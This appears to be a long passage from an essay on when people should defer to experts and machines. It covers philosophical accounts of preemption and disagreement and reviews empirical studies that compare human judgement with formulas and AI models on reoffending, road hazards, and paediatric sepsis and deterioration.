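Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. He compares learning an expert's judgement to learning that a red lamp is shining on objects that look red. The viewer can no longer tell by looking whether they are red, however vivid the impression. Similarly, once an expert's judgement has cancelled a layperson's reasons, she can't use them to show that the expert is wrong. The reasons remain in her mind, which explains how the judgement can still seem crazy to her.

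Grundmann's solution is to limit preemption to reasons within the expert's field. A patient can reject the 4,000 pills because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors gave them. Someone whose calculator displays 2 + 2 = 5 can appeal to what mathematicians and school textbooks agree on. A forecast of raining potatoes conflicts with physics and with common sense about the weather. Grundmann examines eight outrageous claims and finds independent grounds for rejecting six. He accepts that taking the pills could be the rational choice in an isolated community with no access to other medical opinion, though he allows that stakes so high may call for a second physician.

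Most readers will find that hard to accept. In its defence, Grundmann argues that a sense of absurdity is a poor guide to expert claims, and he gives good examples. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly round the equator, the rope will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, although most people guess almost nothing. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the contestant may then switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from one-third to two-thirds, yet about 85 percent of people in studies keep their first choice. These examples show that absurd-sounding claims can be true, but not how often they are, which is what a driver facing a bizarre warning needs to know.

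Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises a further objection to preemption, including its revised versions. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* responds with a narrower thesis, under which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

### Experts and gurus

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, distinguishes relying on an adviser's information from relying on her judgement, which is how she forms opinions from that information. He calls an adviser an expert if a person should defer to her on both. If a weather forecaster is an expert in this sense and puts the chance of rain at 60 percent, the listener should do the same. He calls an adviser a guru if a person should defer to her judgement but also take into account information that the adviser lacks. In Elga's example, he has secretly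 been seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. He should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding.

In symbols, let H be the claim in question, P the listener's probabilities, P′ the adviser's and X the listener's extra information.

- For an expert, P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H).
- For a guru, P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X).

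Elga's idea of a guru lets a person handle a broken-leg case without dismissing the formula. The person asks what the formula would have predicted had it included the broken leg. Likewise, a parent who hears from an oncoming driver that the bridge is out can start from the car's estimate and adjust it for the news, without questioning how well the car interprets its own sensors. In practice, a forecaster can listen to the story about the clouds and revise her forecast, but a car may have no way to receive the driver's shout. The parent then has to estimate how much the shout should change the odds, and nobody has tested how well the parent can do that.

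Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. Even a perfect adviser does not deserve absolute trust, because people can be wrong about which advisers are good.

For advisers who deserve partial deference, Elga proposes a rule about disagreements. When an adviser and I disagree, my confidence that I am right should equal the confidence I would have had, before thinking the question through, that I would be right if we disagreed in those circumstances. Suppose a friend and I are equally good at judging horse races, and we name different winners. If I were justified in being 70 percent sure of my own answer every time this happened, then after many disagreements I could conclude that I was the better judge without ever learning which horses had won, which Elga calls absurd.

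The circumstances of a disagreement can favour one side. If I knew beforehand that my friend thinks badly in hot weather, I may trust myself more on a hot day. If we split a modest restaurant bill and I get $28 each while my friend gets $280, I may also trust my own answer, provided I would have expected to be right in a dispute where the other figure looked absurd to me. Elga and Grundmann disagree about whether absurdity can count against a judgement. Under Elga's rule, that depends on how reliable the person's sense of absurdity is. Researchers could measure this for a particular machine by taking the warnings that users found ridiculous and checking whether those warnings were correct.

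### The exception problem

Nearly everyone in this debate allows some exceptions. A person who wants to use one runs into a difficulty:

1. The record shows that the car judges water more accurately than the parent on roads of this kind.
2. The parent should therefore defer, unless something about this case makes the record a bad guide.
3. The record does not identify such cases in advance, so the parent has to decide whether this is one.
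4. The parent decides that it is, because the water looks shallow and the car is warning anyway.
5. That is a judgement about water, which the parent makes less accurately than the car.
6. The parent's belief that this case is an exception is therefore a weak reason to override.

The parent may still be right in such a disagreement, but would feel much the same if wrong. Experience may not help either. A parent who turns back never finds out how deep the water was, and one who counts every disputed warning as the car's mistake will come to feel like the better judge, as Elga describes.

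The argument fails at the fourth step if the parent has a different kind of reason. Suppose the parent gets out and finds the car's sensor covered in mud. Recognising mud takes no skill at judging floods, and the car's record on floods is no evidence that it detects mud on its sensor better than a person standing beside it. Grundmann defines an expert's field by its methods as well as its subject. In his example, an astrophysicist predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson does, but is no better at seeing that it has arrived.

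Mud on the sensor is a reason to doubt the car's warning, but it doesn't show that the road is safe. In the earlier worked example, the odds of danger were about 1 to 12 when the car warned and the driver saw nothing wrong. If the sensor is useless, the driver has only their own lack of alarm to go on, which leaves 40 dangerous roads and 8,820 safe ones, or odds of about 1 to 220. To minimise expected harm at those odds, a driver should go on if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false stop and turn back if it is 1,000 times as bad. A useless sensor's all-clear is no reassurance either. When the driver feels alarmed and the car reports no danger, the odds of danger are 1 to 116 with a working sensor but about 1 to 6 with a useless one, which makes stopping much easier to justify.

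Even clear exceptions to deferring can mislead people who look for them selectively. A parent who checks the car's sensor only after an unwelcome warning will find faults that excuse driving on, but will miss the same faults when the car gives an all-clear. Elga's rule suggests deciding before the journey what would count as a reason to doubt the car. Most people would accept a blocked sensor as a reason in advance, but few would accept their own impression that the water looks fine.

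Local knowledge is harder to classify. A parent who drives the road every day may know that this dip drains within an hour of the rain stopping. That is a belief about water, but it is based on evidence the car may lack. The first step of the argument is then in doubt, because nobody has shown that the car is the better judge of this dip.

### When the authority is a machine

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes Rico Hauswald as one of the few philosophers who have applied these ideas to AI. On functional accounts of authority such as Hauswald's, an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge, but need not have beliefs or intend to communicate. Some AI systems might then qualify as what Hauswald and Lange call artificial epistemic authorities.

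Several philosophers deny machines that status. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who depend on one another need trust, and that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Opaque AI tools do not fit this view. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can't be epistemic authorities because they can't take responsibility. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not give a machine genuine expertise.

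These objections are weaker than they seem when applied to hazard judgements. A smoke alarm has no beliefs, gives no testimony in the ordinary sense and can't be blamed, but people are right to leave the building when it sounds. Lange's *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare* similarly accepts that trust in a therapy chatbot may be inappropriate, but argues that the chatbot's outputs can still be reasons, with a weight proportional to its demonstrated reliability.

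The lack of intelligible reasons matters more. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a competent colleague's passing remark. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist hasn't seen the test results and can't answer questions about them. A machine that displays only "deep water ahead" puts the parent in the oncologist's position. The warning may be very reliable, but the parent can't tell from it whether the car measured the depth or inferred it from an old map. An explanation would help the parent recognise when the warning is wrong, even if it didn't make the car more accurate.

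Lange argues that opacity makes the standard objections to preemption worse. Users impressed by a machine's record may assume that it already takes into account whatever they know. The machine also doesn't show the hesitation that reveals when a human expert is unsure, and a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained output has no reasoning left. The point about hesitation seems overstated, since many systems compute a probability that designers could display. A machine's inputs are also sometimes easier to establish than a person's. An engineer can list a car's sensors and data feeds, and if road reports are not among them, the parent knows that the news about the bridge is evidence the car lacks.

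His own proposal is a total-evidence view with a strong default. A user should defer to a system that has established its authority, but withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

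These situations are close to the exceptions Grundmann allows, so a driver would do much the same thing in most cases under the rival theories. The fourth situation also raises the exception problem again, because the user has to decide what is plausible. Leaving that decision to the user works well when they have a bridge report that the car could not have received, but badly when they have only a vague feeling that the software has missed something.

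A machine's range of competence is often uncertain as well. Raz's argument begins with a person who can "identify a range of cases" in which the authority does better. People roughly know this range for human professionals, and would be surprised if a doctor who diagnosed rare diseases failed to recognise a broken arm. A machine that succeeds on hard cases may still fail on easy ones. Grundmann suggests that a calculator might be an authority on complicated sums but not on 2 + 2, where people are already as reliable.

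Lange concludes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks on its reliability and a way for users to tell when an exception applies. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close. He also worries that specialists who always defer will lose the skill to notice errors, and hopes that keeping them responsible for exceptions will prevent this. Lackey has a related concern about human authorities, which is that a person who has long ignored all other evidence is left with very little if the authority turns out to be bad.

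EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes the most extreme position in the debate, which it links to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The principle is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because it would be more likely than humans to hold true beliefs. This resembles the track-record argument with no limit on the range of cases. Elga's caution about perfect advisers is especially relevant here, because people would first have to decide that a system was superior in every field, including fields in which they had no good way to check.

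## Studies that score people and formulas on the same cases

Deferring to the better judge requires knowing which judge is better. The most direct test is to have people and a fixed rule separately predict the outcomes of the same cases, which the researchers already know but withhold from both.

Comparing people with a formula is unfair to the people if researchers score the formula on the same cases they used to build it. A formula fitted to 100 old cases will partly reflect the quirks of those cases, so its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on new ones. The comparison can also be unfair if one side has more information than the other, although this matters less when the people have more and still do worse.

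### From Meehl to the meta-analyses

Paul Meehl, whose broken-leg example supports the occasional override, also gathered the first large body of evidence in favour of formulas. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which people, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success, reoffending and violence. The formulas did at least as well in every study. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein point out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas did this using only part of the information available to the clinicians.

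Meehl returned to the question in a 1989 article in *Science* with Robyn Dawes and David Faust. By then, nearly 100 studies in the social sciences had compared human judgement with formulas, and in virtually all of them the formula did at least as well.

In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a pooled statistical summary of earlier studies) of 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate than human experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6 to 16 percent. In roughly half of the studies, the two did about equally well. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl gave a lower figure for the share of the 136 studies favouring the clinician, no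 more than 5 percent.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) reviewed only studies of mental health practitioners, 67 of them from 56 years of research. Statistical methods were again somewhat more accurate, by 13 percent in the most rigorous group of studies. If that is a relative gain, a formula would be right in about 68 cases out of 100 when a clinician was right in 60.

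An advantage of this size is worth having, especially since a formula costs little to run. But a difference in accuracy may not reflect a difference in skill. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared doctors with diagnostic rules on the same patients and concluded that the differences between them probably came from different thresholds. A doctor who orders more scans than the rule would may be more cautious but no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

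### Why simple formulas do well

Dawes argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at knowing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining what they have recorded. In one study he describes, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded specific features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

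Most of these models are linear, meaning they multiply each factor by a weight and add up the results. Dawes found that the weights don't even have to be good. At the University of Oregon, he compared several ways of predicting how highly the psychology faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. A model with weights fitted to past students' exam scores, grades and undergraduate colleges had a correlation of 0.38 with the later ratings, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. Putting the three factors on a common scale and weighting them equally raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's correlation was 0.19, but that figure is shaky because it covers only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. It leaves out any applicants the committee was right to reject.

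Equal weights can beat fitted ones because fitted weights also pick up chance patterns in the data. Dawes says a model may need 15 or 20 past cases for each factor before fitted weights do better on new cases. Designers of a formula for a rare danger may have too few cases for that, so equal weights could serve them better.

A formula also gives the same answer to the same facts every time, and people do not. Suppose a doctor's ratings combine a steady policy with day-to-day variation unrelated to the patient's outcome. If the policy alone would correlate 0.5 with the outcome, and the variation accounts for 36 percent of the variance in the ratings, the ratings will correlate only 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4 with the outcome. A formula that copied the policy without the variation would correlate 0.5, even though it contained no medical knowledge that the doctor lacked.

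Researchers have built such copies using a technique psychologists call bootstrapping. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used the 11 scales of a personality test to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each scale and turned those weights into a formula. For 26 of the 29, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it copied.

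Clinicians who depart from their usual policy because a case seems special are overriding themselves. In Goldberg's study, these departures did more harm than good on average. But the clinicians saw only test scores, so they could not have known about a decisive fact outside the formula, such as a broken leg. The result is evidence against overriding a formula because of a feeling about facts it already includes, but it doesn't show what happens when a person learns something new.

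Dawes knew of one published exception, a study in which Libby asked 43 loan officers to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly, compared with 72 percent for models of the officers' judgements, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own model. Libby thought this might be because the officers were skilled experts with a reliable outcome to predict. Goldberg then reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed financial ratios, and found that 72 percent of the models beat the officers. The result depended on how carefully the models' inputs were prepared, which is a reason for caution about any single comparison.

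People judge similar cases inconsistently outside clinics too. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, matched similar bail cases decided by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76 percent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time.

### When intuition can be trusted

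Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating flaws in intuitive judgement, while Klein spent much of his studying experts whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint article, but they mostly agreed.

Klein's examples include fire commanders, who rarely compare options. A commander recognises the type of fire, thinks of one plan, imagines carrying it out, and changes it only if they foresee a problem. Other researchers studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Detailed interviews about specific incidents revealed cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs in adults.

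Kahneman's formative experience was assessing candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his conviction did not weaken.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that whether an intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. In practice, learning them requires long experience with prompt and clear feedback. A predictable environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but the same choices keep improving the odds. How sure a person feels about an intuition is not a reliable guide to whether it deserves trust.

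Unlike Meehl's studies, research on expert intuition in Klein's tradition usually identifies experts by their reputation among colleagues, because nobody has scored their decisions. A nurse who spots an infection early is impressive, but a hospital would also want to know how often she suspected infection in healthy infants. However, Collins points out in *Expertise* that most fields in which simple formulas beat professionals lacked one of the two conditions. Admissions officers seldom learn how the applicants they rejected would have done, and judges get no rapid feedback on parole decisions. Meehl's results may therefore exaggerate how badly people would do in fields where they can learn from their mistakes.

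Braking meets both conditions. Cars slow down in regular ways, and every press of the brake produces a result within a second, so most people learn to judge how hard to press. Drivers learn much less from crossing floods. A driver who has crossed 20 flooded dips without trouble may feel experienced, but even if one crossing in 20 ended in disaster, a driver would have about a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 in a row. The survivors would have had prompt feedback, but it would have misled them about the danger.

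A parent who sees a child every day gets constant practice at recognising how that child normally breathes, cries and responds. But the parent may never have seen a life-threatening infection, and so has had no chance to learn how it differs from a bad cold. By these two conditions, the parent's sense that the child is not behaving normally deserves more trust than their opinion about the cause.

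Machines also depend on regularity and feedback, because people can fit a formula only to recorded outcomes that follow a pattern. Machines have the advantage that they can pool the experience of thousands of drivers. But if all those drivers turn back when the car warns them, neither they nor the manufacturer will learn how deep the water was.

### The dispute over reoffending

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses answers to 137 questions, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, and gives a risk score from 1 to 10. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared it with 400 people recruited online who had no particular expertise. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of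 the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid also showed that a formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

This may not be a setback for formulas. The second result suggests that much of what anyone can predict about reoffending from a file may come from a couple of facts. If so, people, a two-factor formula and a 137-question tool will all reach about the same maximum accuracy.

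Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Under similar conditions, people and algorithms again did about equally well. In the original experiment, participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which no judge deciding on bail does. Without that feedback, people did clearly worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also did better than people on other sets of defendants, and when both received more risk factors.

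The feedback artificially supplied one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, and participants also learned the base rate from it. Nearly half of the defendants in the original data reoffended, whereas far fewer people commit a new violent crime. If a tenth of defendants reoffend, a formula that never predicts reoffending will be right 90 percent of the time, while a participant with a sensitivity and a specificity of 62 percent will be right 62 percent of the time. A large gap in accuracy at a low base rate can therefore arise even if the formula is no better at picking out the dangerous defendants. The result with the richer list of factors is harder to explain this way, and it fits Dawes's view that people struggle to combine many pieces of information.

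Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and think the feedback probably explains the good performance in Dressel and Farid's experiment. They also point out that the winning tools are weak. A systematic review of six instruments for pretrial decisions found AUROC values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The outcome data behind these figures are also imperfect, because studies usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which miss unreported crimes and rise and fall with the amount of policing.

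### Testing people and machines on road hazards

In the older studies, doctors described the biopsies and psychologists administered the tests, and the formula only combined the results. Software that judges a flooded road must first find the water in a camera image. Meehl's evidence does not show that machines are good at making such observations, and Dawes thought that knowing what to look for was the special skill of human experts.

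Hazard-perception videos can test both stages at once. Learner drivers in Britain watch 14 clips filmed from the driver's position and click when they see a hazard developing. A click earns up to five points, with fewer for slower clicks and none for clicks before the scoring period begins. Researchers could run an AI model on the same clips and compare the scores.

The scores would need careful interpretation. People watch a continuous video, while many general-purpose AI models receive a series of still frames and could miss the movement that reveals a hazard. A model may also have seen practice clips and their answers during training. Every clip in the British test contains at least one hazard, so a good score is a poor guide to how many false warnings a judge would give on an ordinary drive. Human examiners decided when each scoring period begins, so a machine that detected a real danger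 earlier than they thought possible would get no credit for it.

A video also leaves out some of the information each judge would normally have. A car with radar or laser sensors can measure distances that can only be estimated from video, and a driver can turn their head, feel the tyres slip or hear water under the floor. A model that does worse than people on the clips might outperform them in a car with its full set of sensors, and the reverse is just as possible.

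### What a case file leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. They write a judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that nobody recorded and ε for distractions such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. Laboratory studies usually give people and the machine only X. The participants therefore lack U, which might have improved their predictions, but also avoid ε, which would have made them worse. Real judges could do better or worse than the participants, depending on which effect is larger, and the experiments can't show which is.

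Some facts about a case do go unrecorded. For each magistrate in Harris County, Manchanda and colleagues found some decisions, between 2 and 33 percent of the total, that no good simple model of that magistrate could reproduce. They read the hearing records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a mistake in the data, charges in another county, or details that the dataset did not contain. This shows that the magistrates were often responding to something real, but not that doing so improved their decisions.

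Participants also have to judge from the case file alone, whereas a parent who has stopped the car at the edge of the water can get out and look at a marker post, phone someone in the village, or wait two minutes to see whether the water is rising. Sometimes the best response to an uncertain hazard is to collect more information, but people get no credit for that in a study that only accepts an immediate yes or no.

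Finally, a tool can be more accurate than the judges it advises and still have little effect because they disregard it, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out. Similarly, a car that judges recorded floods more accurately than drivers in every comparison would still leave the parent's child in danger if the parent had learned to dismiss its warnings.

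## Diagnostic studies of children in danger

A parent knows how a child usually breathes, sleeps and complains, and little of this reaches a hospital record. Several research teams have tested how useful that knowledge is by asking parents how worried they are and then finding out how ill the children were. Other teams have built models that predict serious illness from the record alone. Few studies have compared parents' worry with such models on the same children, so any comparison has to draw on studies that differ in their hospitals, illnesses and questions.

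### What parents detect

Pöyry, Turunen and colleagues (2026), in *Parental Ability to Identify Severe Illnesses in Their Children*, gave a questionnaire to the parents of 2,375 children at an emergency department in northern Finland before a doctor examined the child. The researchers counted an illness as severe if the child needed, for example, more than 24 hours in hospital, intravenous fluids, inhaled medication or surgery. By this fairly broad definition, 23.9 percent of the children were severely ill. Moderate or high parental worry had a sensitivity of 91.0 percent and a specificity of 17.5 percent for severe illness.

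The high sensitivity is weak evidence that parents can recognise severe illness, because most were worried whether or not their child was severely ill. Out of 1,000 such children, about 239 would be severely ill. Parents would be worried about 217 of these children and about 628 of the other 761. The children of these 845 worried parents have about a 26 percent chance of severe illness, barely more than the 24 percent for any child in the waiting room. Of the 155 children whose parents are not worried, 22 are severely ill, or about 14 percent. A parent's lack of worry is therefore somewhat reassuring, but not enough to justify sending a child home.

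A "yes" to the more alarming question of whether the child was particularly ill or something was seriously wrong had a sensitivity of 49.4 percent and a specificity of 72.7 percent, although more than a fifth of parents left that question blank. Questions about specific signs had sensitivities from 17.8 percent, for whether the child paid less attention than usual when a parent spoke, to 57.8 percent, for whether the child was clearly tired. All were far below the sensitivity of general worry. However, only about 11 percent of the children without a severe illness paid less attention than usual.

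Pöyry and colleagues also trained a model on all the parents' answers. It predicted hospital admission with an AUROC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.61 for feverish children under two. So the answers contained some information, but not much, about which children were sickest.

These parents had already made the more important judgement about danger when they decided to go to hospital. The data exclude families who stayed at home and 45 children who needed immediate attention on arrival. The study measures how well parents' worry distinguishes sick children from less sick ones among families who already thought a hospital visit was sensible.

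Staff at an Australian health service asked caregivers, "Are you worried your child is getting worse?" before measuring each set of vital signs, such as heart rate and breathing rate. *When a parent is worried that their child is getting worse, listen!* (Mills, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 190,000 answers about more than 24,000 children. Fewer than 5 percent of caregivers said yes. Of their children, 6.9 percent went to intensive care, compared with 1.8 percent of the others. After adjustment for other variables, concern was more strongly associated with intensive care than any abnormal vital sign was. In about 19 percent of cases, concern came before any abnormal vital sign, by a median of more than seven hours.

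Monash University's *Research finds a parent's intuition for their child's health* describes children whose caregivers were concerned as about four times more likely to need intensive care, which Mills calls "a signal we can't afford to ignore". That is a good reason to respond when a parent speaks up, but it doesn't mean that parents notice most deteriorations. If 5 percent of caregivers were concerned, their children made up only about 17 percent of those who went to intensive care. Staff also followed escalation procedures when a caregiver voiced concern, so some children may have reached intensive care because their parents spoke up, which would make concern look more predictive than it was.

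*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* (Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues, 2019), a smaller study from Riga, compared how parents and doctors judged the same 162 feverish children, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection such as pneumonia. Parents felt that this illness differed from earlier ones in 38 of those 46 children. Doctors had a gut feeling that something was seriously wrong in only 23 of them, but raised far fewer false alarms.

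The table below compares the three studies, with all figures as percentages. The Australian sensitivity, specificity and base rate are estimates that assume 5 percent of caregivers were concerned.

| Judge and question | Sensitivity | Specificity | Base rate | Danger if concerned | Danger if not concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish parents: moderately or highly worried | 91.0 | 17.5 | 23.9 | 26 | 14 |
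| Australian caregivers: child getting worse | about 17 | about 95 | about 2 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Latvian parents: illness is different | 82.6 | 41.2 | 28.4 | 36 | 15 |
| Latvian doctors: gut feeling | 50.0 | 83.6 | 28.4 | 55 | 19 |

The Finnish and Australian parents probably differed less than their figures suggest. A frightened parent asked about worry in a waiting room will say yes much more readily than a parent asked repeatedly on a ward whether their child is getting worse.

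The Latvian doctors' judgement was most informative when they felt sure that the illness would pass by itself. Of the 46 children they felt this about, 44 had no serious bacterial infection. Their gut feeling of danger may have added little to the observable signs, since in 21 of the 23 cases where it was correct, the doctor had also recorded a recognised warning sign such as drowsiness or rapid breathing. The figures for parents are less certain because parents answered up to 48 hours after admission, and some had probably heard the doctors' opinion by then.

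About 60 percent of the Latvian parents thought that fever was in itself a sign of serious illness, and 32 percent thought that a temperature above 39°C was life-threatening. Such beliefs could make parents' concern less informative, but Urbane and colleagues found no association between the first belief and concern that this illness was different. Parents with more children or more education did not predict infections better than other parents.

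### Parents, doctors and a six-fact model

The most direct comparison concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Impact of parental and healthcare professional concern* (Sever, Schlapbach and colleagues, 2023) studied 492 children being evaluated for sepsis at two Australian emergency departments, about 24 percent of whom had it. Parents, nurses and doctors rated how ill each child seemed, and the researchers compared their ratings with a model based on six facts available on arrival: age, fast heart rate, fast breathing, irritability, breathing difficulty and chronic disease.

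Parents' concern had an AUROC of 0.53, which is hard to tell from guessing, while the model scored 0.75 on the same children. Nurses scored 0.57 against the model's 0.66, and doctors scored 0.63 against its 0.70. The model's score varied because not every adult completed a survey, so each comparison covers a different group of children. The doctors were much closer to the model than the parents were, and the margins of error for the doctors and the model overlap.

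The study's design caused some of the parents' disadvantage. The survey asked parents how severe the illness was but didn't mention sepsis, which the researchers defined by signs of organ dysfunction that a parent can't measure. Parental concern could also prompt an evaluation for sepsis. If a hospital evaluated only the children of worried parents, worry might be useless for ranking the children in the department, even if it were an excellent way to find sick children in the town.

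The model also had an advantage, because the researchers scored it on the same children they had used to fit its weights. The model used only six facts and the parents' group included 84 cases of sepsis, so this probably raised its score a little, but not from 0.53 to 0.75. Parents seem to be much worse than a simple formula at telling which of several sick children has sepsis. The study can't show whether they are worse at deciding when to leave for the hospital.

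### Predicting sepsis from two million visits

In *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis*, Alpern, Scott and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,604,422 emergency visits to five American health systems and tested them on 719,298 later visits. The models used the first four hours of each record to predict which children without sepsis would develop it within 48 hours of arrival. The better model had an AUROC of 0.94.

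PECARN, the research network whose emergency departments supplied the data, reports that this model had a specificity of 80.7 percent at a sensitivity of 90 percent. Only 0.37 percent of the children in the test developed sepsis. Among 100,000 such children, the model would catch 333 of the 370 who developed sepsis and give about 19,200 false alarms, so one alert in 59 would be correct. Northwestern University's *AI Models Predict Sepsis in Children, May Enable Preemptive Care* (2025) describes models that "accurately identify children at high risk for sepsis". That fairly describes how well they rank children, but a parent whose child is flagged should know that the chance of sepsis is still under 2 percent.

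The model is more informative when it does not flag a child. Only about one in 2,200 unflagged children would develop sepsis, compared with one in 270 of all the children.

What staff do after an alert determines whether 58 false alarms for each correct one are too many. Under the rule explained earlier, acting on an alert is worthwhile if missing a case of sepsis does more than 58 times as much harm as acting needlessly. Taking a second set of vital signs easily meets that condition. A night in hospital on intravenous antibiotics may not, since *Using machine learning to predict sepsis in kids* (Don't Forget the Bubbles) reports that about 2.2 percent of the visits that met the sepsis criteria ended in death. PECARN recommends using the models to decide which children need closer reassessment, and advises against using them to trigger treatment automatically.

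When a condition is rare, most alerts can be false even if the model is good. *Sepsis prediction in hospitalized children model development and validation* describes an older model for children already in hospital, which was correct in one alert out of seven. Sepsis affected 1.4 percent of those children, about four times the rate in the emergency department. If an alert raised the odds of sepsis by the same factor in an emergency department, only about one alert in 25 would be correct.

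Alpern and colleagues did not ask doctors to make predictions about the same children, so their study cannot show that the models are better than staff. The models also depend partly on staff judgement, because one of their inputs is the triage nurse's rating of how urgent the case is. They did about as well without that rating, but Don't Forget the Bubbles points out that staff judgement may also reach the models through missing measurements. For example, staff may not have recorded a child's oxygen level because they saw no sign of breathing trouble.

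### P-WIN against the clinicians' huddle

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a striking recent result in favour of a machine. It describes P-WIN, a model built for the paediatric intensive care unit at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN combines 550 facts about medication, laboratory results, vital signs, age and sex to predict four kinds of emergency: resuscitation, connection to a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs, a small emergency dose of adrenaline, and the unplanned insertion of a breathing tube.

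Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, then ran the model on live data for 90 days without showing its alerts to staff. The model made a new prediction for each patient every 30 minutes. There were 99 qualifying emergencies among 1,005 patients, and P-WIN gave an alert between 1 and 24 hours before 73 percent of them. An older rule-based warning tool did so for 39 percent. The clinical teams met in a "huddle" at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. to name patients at high risk, and they had named the patient before 23 percent of the emergencies.

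Running the model silently removes one common problem, because staff could not change their behaviour in response to its alerts. But the comparison with the huddle is unfair to the clinicians. P-WIN could assess each patient 48 times a day, while the huddle met twice. A child who arrived at ten in the morning and collapsed at six in the evening would never have come up at a huddle. The teams also had a broader task, which was to name patients who might have trouble during the coming shift. These included patients facing the risky removal of a breathing tube, which was not one of the four emergencies.

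P-WIN and the huddle also had different thresholds. About 4 percent of P-WIN's alerts were followed by an emergency within the set period, compared with 10 percent of the huddle's. If each emergency caught corresponds to one correct alert, P-WIN gave about 1,800 alerts to catch 72 emergencies, and the huddle gave about 230 to catch 23. P-WIN therefore caught one more emergency for about every 32 extra alerts. Many of the extra alerts were repeats for the same patients, so the two were almost equally precise when Tweedy and colleagues counted hospital stays instead of alerts.

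A fairer test would limit P-WIN to as many false alarms as the huddle gave. Tweedy and colleagues made a similar adjustment when comparing P-WIN with the rule-based tool. With the number of alerts equal, P-WIN still caught 61 percent of emergencies, while the tool caught 39 percent, which is good evidence that P-WIN is the better of the two automated systems. They did not report the same test for the huddle. *Early prediction of unplanned critical care transfers in children* uses a suitable method for a model on ordinary wards. It sets the model's threshold so that its specificity at least matches that of the clinicians' own warning flag.

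Prevention creates another bias. If the huddle names a child and the staff then prevent an emergency, the records will show a false alarm instead of a correct prediction. Nobody knows how often this happened. P-WIN's alerts were silent, so they couldn't prevent emergencies and make the model's correct predictions look like false alarms.

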